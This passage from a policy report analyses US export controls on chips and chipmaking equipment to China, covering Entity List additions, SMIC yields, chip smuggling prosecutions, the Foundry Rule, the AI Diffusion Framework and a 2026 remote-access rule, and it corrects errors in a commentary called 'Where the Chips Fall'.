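BIS responded with two foreign direct product rules. One covers the most advanced machines when the seller knows they are going to China or another restricted destination. The other covers a much longer list of machines, but only in transactions involving companies that BIS has marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Under either rule, a foreign-made machine comes under US law if its maker used specified American technology, if the factory that built it relied on equipment derived from such technology, or if it contains a component from such a factory. *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a guide by the American law firm Covington, describes controlling a machine because of a component as a new approach.

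The component that triggers the rule is usually a computer chip. Nearly every modern chip factory uses some American equipment, so BIS told exporters to treat even a single chip inside a listed machine as a red flag that the rule applies. Allen points out that the rule could in principle cover even a tool that a Chinese company builds using only Chinese chips.

The commentary misstates this provision when it says the "single chip de minimis" covers "any equipment produced in facilities containing even a single U.S. chip". The chip has to be in the machine itself, not in the facility that made it. The wording also conflates two provisions. The zero de minimis rule requires a US-origin chip, while the foreign direct product rules also cover chips made abroad with American tools. Both apply only to listed kinds of machines for certain destinations or buyers, not to "any equipment".

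### Exemptions for allies

Companies shipping from Japan, the Netherlands and the other exempt countries generally don't need an American licence under the rule on advanced machines. The exemption depends on where a machine is shipped from, so a Japanese company keeps it for sales from Japan but can lose it by moving production to Malaysia. In early 2024 ASML had threatened to leave the Netherlands, and the new rules reduced its incentive to go. The exemption covers equipment but not memory, so Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to ship advanced HBM from South Korea.

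Neither South Korea nor Singapore received the full carve-out that Harithas and Schumacher seem to describe, but Allen overstates when he calls exports from both countries "fully subject" to the new rules. South Korea belongs to Country Group A:5, a wider group of friendly countries, so a Korean company shipping equipment from South Korea to a Footnote 5 company needs a licence for tools in category 3B993 but not for the rest of the long list. Singapore is outside that group and gets no such general relief. South Korea could earn a full exemption by adopting matching controls, but Allen thought it might prefer to remain under the American rule, because China would have less reason to retaliate against controls that South Korea had not chosen.

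### The Entity List and the bridge at SMIC

Controls that depend on what a plant makes can fail when one company runs old and new production lines side by side. Harithas and Schumacher describe two SMIC plants, one for advanced chips and one for older ones, connected by a bridge with an automated track that carried wafers between them. A supplier could lawfully sell equipment to the older plant even though the two plants operated as one.

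BIS now treats a physical connection of this kind as a red flag. Both buildings fall under the strict controls unless the exporter can show that the one it supplies does no advanced production. BIS can still clear a plant through an advisory opinion, so the commentary goes too far in crediting the change with "ensuring" that no restricted sales reach connected plants. Allen notes that BIS generally issues advisory opinions alone and without publishing them.

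Naming companies leaves less room for argument about what a plant makes, and it helps allied governments, which have fewer staff to investigate buyers. Most of the 140 organisations that BIS added to the Entity List in December were Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries. BIS also gave 16 organisations a Footnote 5 marking. Covington counts nine of the 16 among the 140 additions, and the other seven were already on the list, so the two groups contain 147 organisations in total. Harithas and Schumacher imply a total of 156 by writing that BIS listed the 16 and then "140 other companies". They name SwaySure, a memory company, among the 140 "others", but it is one of the nine in both groups.

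The commentary also describes the Footnote 5 organisations as Huawei affiliates, but only some are. The group includes SMIC and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and BIS's stated concern was the organisations' role in making advanced chips. According to another law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a presumption of denial applies to most of the 140 new entries, but some Footnote 5 companies get case-by-case review for less sensitive items.

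BIS weakened the package by leaving out CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. Harithas and Schumacher do not mention the omission. Press reports that Allen cites put CXMT's capacity at 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 and 200,000 in 2024, with a target of 300,000. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024. The lack of EUV machines matters less for memory than for processors, and Micron was still competing without them. Allen attributes the omission to CXMT's value as a customer for equipment makers, and an unconfirmed report said that Japan had argued forcefully against listing it.

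BIS listed XMC, which Allen identifies as Huawei's main partner for HBM, but created an exception that lets the company buy less advanced equipment. Exporters must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm every year that XMC isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. BIS expected about 306 such notices a year for XMC, the only eligible plant, so it evidently foresaw substantial trade. Allen objects that XMC could buy equipment for older chips and convert it to HBM production later, when BIS could do little about it.

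### Output and equipment after the controls

In March 2025 Allen reported that SMIC was making about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month. About 80 Ascend 910B processor dies fit on a wafer, and about 16 of them, or 20 percent, were fully functional. The *Financial Times* had reported a yield of about 40 percent, but Allen's industry sources rejected that figure. Allen suggests it may include dies that work at reduced performance.

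The 20 percent yield partly reflects the size of the Ascend die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of defect-free dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. The Ascend die measures 6.66 square centimetres, which implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre at SMIC. Nvidia's processors had a defect-free yield of about 41.5 percent when the company moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. If that figure refers to the A100, which measures 8.26 square centimetres, TSMC had about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. On this rough model, SMIC's defect density was a little more than twice what TSMC's had been five years earlier.

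SMIC was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Before the Dutch restricted DUV machines in 2023, it had bought enough of them to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month. Allen's sources said that SMIC solved much of the problem by buying unused American equipment from two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei plant. SiEn and Pensun had told suppliers that they would make only older chips. The parties negotiated the sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it early in 2025, so adding such companies to the Entity List in December 2024 came too late to keep the machines from SMIC.

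With this equipment SMIC aimed to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used all of them for Ascend chips, the calculation would be:

50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20 percent = 800,000 working dies a month

Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, and about three-quarters of the chips survived packaging, which leaves about 300,000 chips a month. This is an upper limit, because Huawei also needed 7 nm wafers for phones and other products and would have to obtain the HBM. In his December 2025 testimony, Allen still described SMIC as stuck at 7 nm.

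*Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a study from the South Korean government research institute KIEP, associates the October 2022 controls with a 32.5 percent decline in Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment. The effect was strongest in regions with advanced production and foreign-owned plants, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Korean exports to China fell substantially, while Dutch exports rose.

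The 32.5 percent figure does not measure lost Chinese capacity. Some of the missing purchases may have been for Korean-owned plants, and the rise in Dutch exports is consistent with stockpiling of lithography machines. Allen told the Senate that China had remained a large and growing market for equipment, and that the controls had shifted its purchases towards less advanced machines. The controls seem to have limited the kind of chips China could make more than the number.

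### Whether the controls hastened self-sufficiency

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, warned in 2023 that the controls risked creating "an ecosystem that's led by competitors". On this view, Chinese factories preferred foreign suppliers until U.S. controls made those suppliers unreliable, which gave Chinese suppliers customers they could not have won on their own.

China was seeking self-sufficiency in chips long before October 2022. Beijing published targets for its chip industry in the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, and BIS traces the ambition back decades. But Allen identifies the US action against the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018 as a turning point, after which Xi Jinping and other leaders spoke with new urgency about self-reliance. In 2019 YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology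 from its production. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it acted because it feared future ones. Export controls could therefore encourage self-sufficiency before they took effect.

Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency but denies that this proves they sped up China's progress toward it. China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid gains in electric cars without American export controls, and Tesla helped the car industry by training its suppliers. Foreign equipment makers used to give Chinese chip plants similar help, sometimes including research on advanced processes, but the 2022 rules cut off much of it. Allen also cites a Bernstein Research analysis that found technical and market complexity predicted China's progress in each part of the chip industry better than the extent of export controls did.

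The Bernstein comparison is weaker than it looks, because Washington deliberately controlled the technologies that China would find hardest to replace. Progress in those areas could be slow because the technologies are difficult, yet still faster than it would have been without the controls. The YMTC case is better evidence that American pressure changed behaviour, since the company formed new partnerships with Chinese equipment makers during its campaign. Those equipment makers gained customers but later lost lawful access to American components and expertise, and the evidence doesn't show which effect was larger. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that his network of more than 2,000 companies aimed for over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

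## Smuggling, shell companies and the limits of enforcement

Chinese companies that could not make enough advanced chips, or buy them lawfully, could still get them through front companies and smugglers. Harithas and Schumacher write in two short passages that BIS responded to purchases through foreign subsidiaries in 2023 by extending the controls to 43 more countries, and to smuggled orders worth over $100 million in 2024 by adding eight red flags and a new "knowledge standard". Both problems were real, but Harithas and Schumacher misread most of the remedies.

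### The remedies of 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the countries from existing lists of those that raise national security or missile technology concerns or are under an American arms embargo. "Where the Chips Fall" says instead that BIS picked countries with strong ties to China. BIS did want to stop chips from passing through these countries to China. But outside the arms-embargoed group, it presumed that it would approve licence applications unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country such as China. A front company that hid its owners could therefore expect a licence. The lists also left out Singapore and Malaysia, which BIS later singled out as diversion risks.

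The commentary omits BIS's more direct remedy for foreign subsidiaries. From November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. BIS wanted to stop such companies from setting up data centres abroad and training AI models there. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in India could lawfully buy the chips under the 2022 rule, but not under the new one unless the seller had a licence. In countries outside the listed groups, however, the requirement applied only if the seller had "knowledge" of who the buyer was.

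That standard predates December 2024. BIS's guidance to exporters, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, dates from 1996, and in November 2024 it already explained how companies should act "under this knowledge standard". A company may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing where a product is going. But if nothing looks suspicious, it has no duty to check what a customer says. The commentary describes a much stricter, general duty to demonstrate due diligence.

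The eight new red flags were a weak answer to chip smuggling. In the later version of the BIS supplement, three of them concern only chip factories and their equipment. One mentions AI chips by name and covers orders whose final user is unclear. Two others would help with the Huawei affiliates that the Entity List had missed, since they cover new customers that share senior staff with a listed company or want a product designed for one. Several much older flags fit chip smuggling better, such as a customer with little business background, an offer of cash for a very expensive item, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

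### How diversion works and who gains from it

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, reports that American prosecutors describe a common pattern. A front company with a respectable name buys the hardware, the paperwork names a customer that never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. The first sale can look lawful to the supplier, and inspections don't always detect the diversion. The Information reported in December 2024 that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

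Allen pointed out in December 2024 that nobody had described a credible way of smuggling AI chips in which the chip company didn't receive the full price. The company's only financial reason to prevent smuggling was therefore the risk of a fine. The largest administrative penalty in BIS's history was $300 million, while the Chinese market for AI chips was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. At a 60 percent profit margin, a company would earn back a fine of that size from $500 million of sales.

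Allen's later point about scarce supply complicates this. Nvidia could turn away a suspicious buyer and sell the same chips to someone else, so it had little to gain from diversion, even if the risk to it was also small. Resellers and brokers have more to gain, because they can charge Chinese buyers extra for chips those buyers can't get lawfully.

### The evidence up to early 2025

Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 to China. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. In mid-2024 The Information interviewed participants in eight separate networks, and each network provided evidence of Chinese transactions worth more than $100 million. Together, those transactions come to at least $800 million, or about 20,000 chips if each cost $40,000 including its share of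 a server. The figures come from people in the trade, who may have exaggerated. But it makes sense that smuggling grew after BIS closed the legal route.

Singapore's place in Nvidia's accounts is weaker evidence. Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore rose from less than $1 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter of 2024. Allen thought this might be a sign of smuggling, and questioned whether Singapore had enough spare electricity to run so many chips. His March 2025 paper contains a simpler explanation. In Nvidia's latest financial year, Singapore was the billing location for 18 percent of revenue but the shipping location for only 2 percent. With total revenue of about $130 billion, roughly $21 billion of goods were billed to Singapore and shipped elsewhere. International companies often handle their invoices through Singapore, so most of those chips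 may have gone to lawful customers. Still, the gap shows that billing location is a poor guide to where chips end up. Singapore has since arrested three people accused of helping to smuggle AI chips to China.

In December 2024 Allen judged that the smuggling was significant, but nowhere near the scale Chinese companies would need to keep up with the next generation of data centres.

### Huawei's chips from TSMC

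The largest known diversion involved Huawei's own processors, not Nvidia's. American rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs since 2020, so Huawei ordered them through shell companies. Government officials told Allen that TSMC made more than two million dies, the individual pieces of silicon, for the Ascend 910B, and that Huawei now had all of them. An unnamed Taiwanese official acknowledged to the *New York Times* that Huawei had received such chips, but the two million figure depends on Allen's anonymous sources.

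Two million dies are enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, or about 750,000 if a quarter fail during packaging. By comparison, Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. SMIC would have needed more than six months to make two million working dies, even if it had devoted its entire 7 nm output of 20,000 wafers a month to them. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running finished models but was unattractive for training new ones.

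Huawei used shell companies to get a large supply of AI processors from TSMC, the best chip manufacturer in the world. "Where the Chips Fall" doesn't mention the case, although Washington had ordered TSMC in early November 2024 to stop shipping AI chips to China. This is a serious omission. The paper does discuss how hard it is to identify Huawei's affiliates, but only in connection with chip factories in China.

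BIS had tried to prevent this in 2023 with a red flag that warned chip factories about orders from Chinese-headquartered companies for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Rule, explains why that was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limits. A customer can misstate what its chip will do, and its contract may prevent the factory from examining the design. The customer can also have another company package several dies together later, making the finished product far more powerful than any die the factory made.

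Since the Foundry Rule was issued in January 2025, BIS has presumed that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip. Unless the factory can rebut that presumption, it needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world. The factory can rebut it if the designer is one of 33 companies that BIS approved at the outset, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries can also qualify, but the factory must vet them and report their orders to BIS every quarter. For other designers, the factory or an approved packaging company must confirm that the finished product has few enough transistors. BIS based the test on transistor counts and manufacturing processes because factories and packagers can verify these themselves.

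The rule took effect on 16 January, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Allen thought that it would probably make it impossible for Chinese AI firms to use TSMC through shell companies, but that an approved designer might still order chips on Huawei's behalf.

### BIS's resources and methods

BIS has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, according to Allen. It must license and police exports of hundreds of kinds of technology, to Russia and Iran as well as China. One smuggled order can be worth more than half its annual budget. Allen recommends more money, more enforcement agents, better data analysis and the kind of help that American intelligence agencies gave during the Cold War. In February 2025, however, the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for export violations.

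A small agency like the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to rely on exporters to check their customers, and on rules that are hard to get around. Allen's complaint that BIS updated its controls only once a year is therefore partly about enforcement, since smugglers and shell companies adapt within weeks. When companies asked for more notice of new rules, BIS itself replied in 2023 that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components.

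Allen also objects that BIS generally issues advisory opinions without giving other departments a say, and seldom publishes them. BIS can use these letters to clear a factory or to settle whether a buyer is likely to pass equipment on. Industry sources told him that the letters had helped greatly to expand lawful sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and government sources described BIS as more sympathetic to exporters than other agencies. BIS's legal duty to protect companies' confidential information could justify keeping names and technical details secret, but doesn't explain why other departments should have no say.

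Shell companies are a further problem because the Entity List restricts companies by name. Industry sources told Allen that after BIS listed the Chinese memory maker YMTC in December 2022, it kept buying most of the American equipment it wanted through other companies. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. An exporter that knew a listed firm owned part of a company had to find out how large the stake was or apply for a licence. BIS suspended this requirement in November 2025, until 9 November 2026.

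### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a month after the commentary appeared, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework. It required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that varied by country.

| Destination | Main terms |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Companies with headquarters in these countries could generally buy for use there without individual licences |
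| Most other countries, including Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates | Licence required, with a national cap on computing power, but small orders and approved data-centre operators had separate terms |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries | BIS would normally refuse |

Each country in the middle group was ordinarily capped at 790 million units of TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A single company could receive another 26.9 million a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud providers from the first group could build more if they met security conditions and kept at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the first group, with no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it.

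The case for the framework rests on the smuggling record. A rule that covers only some countries encourages smugglers to buy in others, while a national cap limits what they can obtain even if BIS fails to recognise a front company. The framework also gave governments that wanted better terms a reason to improve their own policing. Allen suggested that Singapore's greater attention to chip smuggling might reflect its concern about being in the middle group.

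But the caps also restricted honest buyers. Nvidia and other American companies opposed the framework, arguing that it would push customers towards foreign suppliers. Countries such as Poland and Switzerland were in the middle group despite their close ties to the United States. The framework would also have added a great deal of work for BIS, and smugglers could have exploited its exception for small orders. Thirty front companies that lied about who they were, as smugglers already did, could each buy 1,700 chips a year and together exceed a country's three-year cap without applying for a licence.

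Companies were supposed to comply with the framework from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it, saying it was too complex and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The Foundry Rule remained in place. Because the framework's main requirements never applied, there is no direct evidence of how well it would have stopped smuggling.

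### Prosecutions and estimates to December 2026

The Justice Department has since brought much larger cases. In March 2026, it charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro in a case involving at least $2.5 billion worth of AI technology, according to Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026). They allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another arrest on 1 October, of a technology company's owner accused of smuggling servers to China.

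Faisal counts four federal cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, involving about $974 million of chips and servers in total. Prosecutors charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five prosecutions and describes relabelled goods. These tallies may overlap with the individual cases, so adding them all together could count some cases twice.

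Taiwan has begun to prosecute as well. In August 2026 its prosecutors charged nine people, including Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, that is 1,040 Nvidia B300s. It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. Prison deters a manager more than a fine on the company does, so such cases may strengthen the weak incentives Allen described.

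The total number of diverted chips is still very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Court cases allow a rough check. The Super Micro case is evidently not one of Faisal's four, since it is larger than those four combined. Together the five cases involve about $3.5 billion. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 87,000 chips, spread over more than one year.

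This could overstate the scale of smuggling, because the figures include unproven allegations and may include shipments that never arrived, or understate it, because investigators don't find every network. But the Super Micro case alone involves about three times the minimum for The Information's eight networks. At the same price, that would be about 62,500 chips, nearly a third as many as xAI had in its Memphis cluster in early 2025. Allen's judgement that smuggling was too small to keep Chinese developers competitive was reasonable on the evidence of 2024 but looks less secure now.

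### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also use restricted chips without smuggling any, by renting them in a data centre abroad and sending them work over the internet. Export controls apply mainly to the movement of goods, software and technology, and a rented chip stays where it is. The 2023 rule covered sales to a Chinese cloud provider's data centre in Malaysia, for example, but it did not stop a Malaysian company from buying the same chips and renting them to Chinese developers. The rules of 2022 to 2024 left this route open, and "Where the Chips Fall" doesn't discuss it.

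A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said that the rule, written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, would prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries.

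The same rule restored the earlier licence requirements for the wider 2023 country groups. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, and made the presumption in the Foundry Rule harder to rebut. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the result is significantly more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. The rule revives part of the AI Diffusion Framework's geographical approach, but not its worldwide licence requirement.

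Remote access should be easier to police than smuggling in one respect, because a large data centre can't disappear and its owner will want more American chips in future. But the owner has to know who its customers are, and a Chinese developer could rent through a front company, much as Huawei ordered chips through one. Customers may also divide their work among several providers to stay below the threshold of "significant" computing power. Remote access seems to have mattered to at least one leading Chinese developer, Moonshot, which expected its releases to slow down without overseas computing.

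The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters from the new licence requirement for the five added countries if the supplier reports the sales. That exemption may need close attention because a CBS News investigation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A sale within the United States is not normally an export, so such a company could acquire the chips before BIS had any licence application to review.
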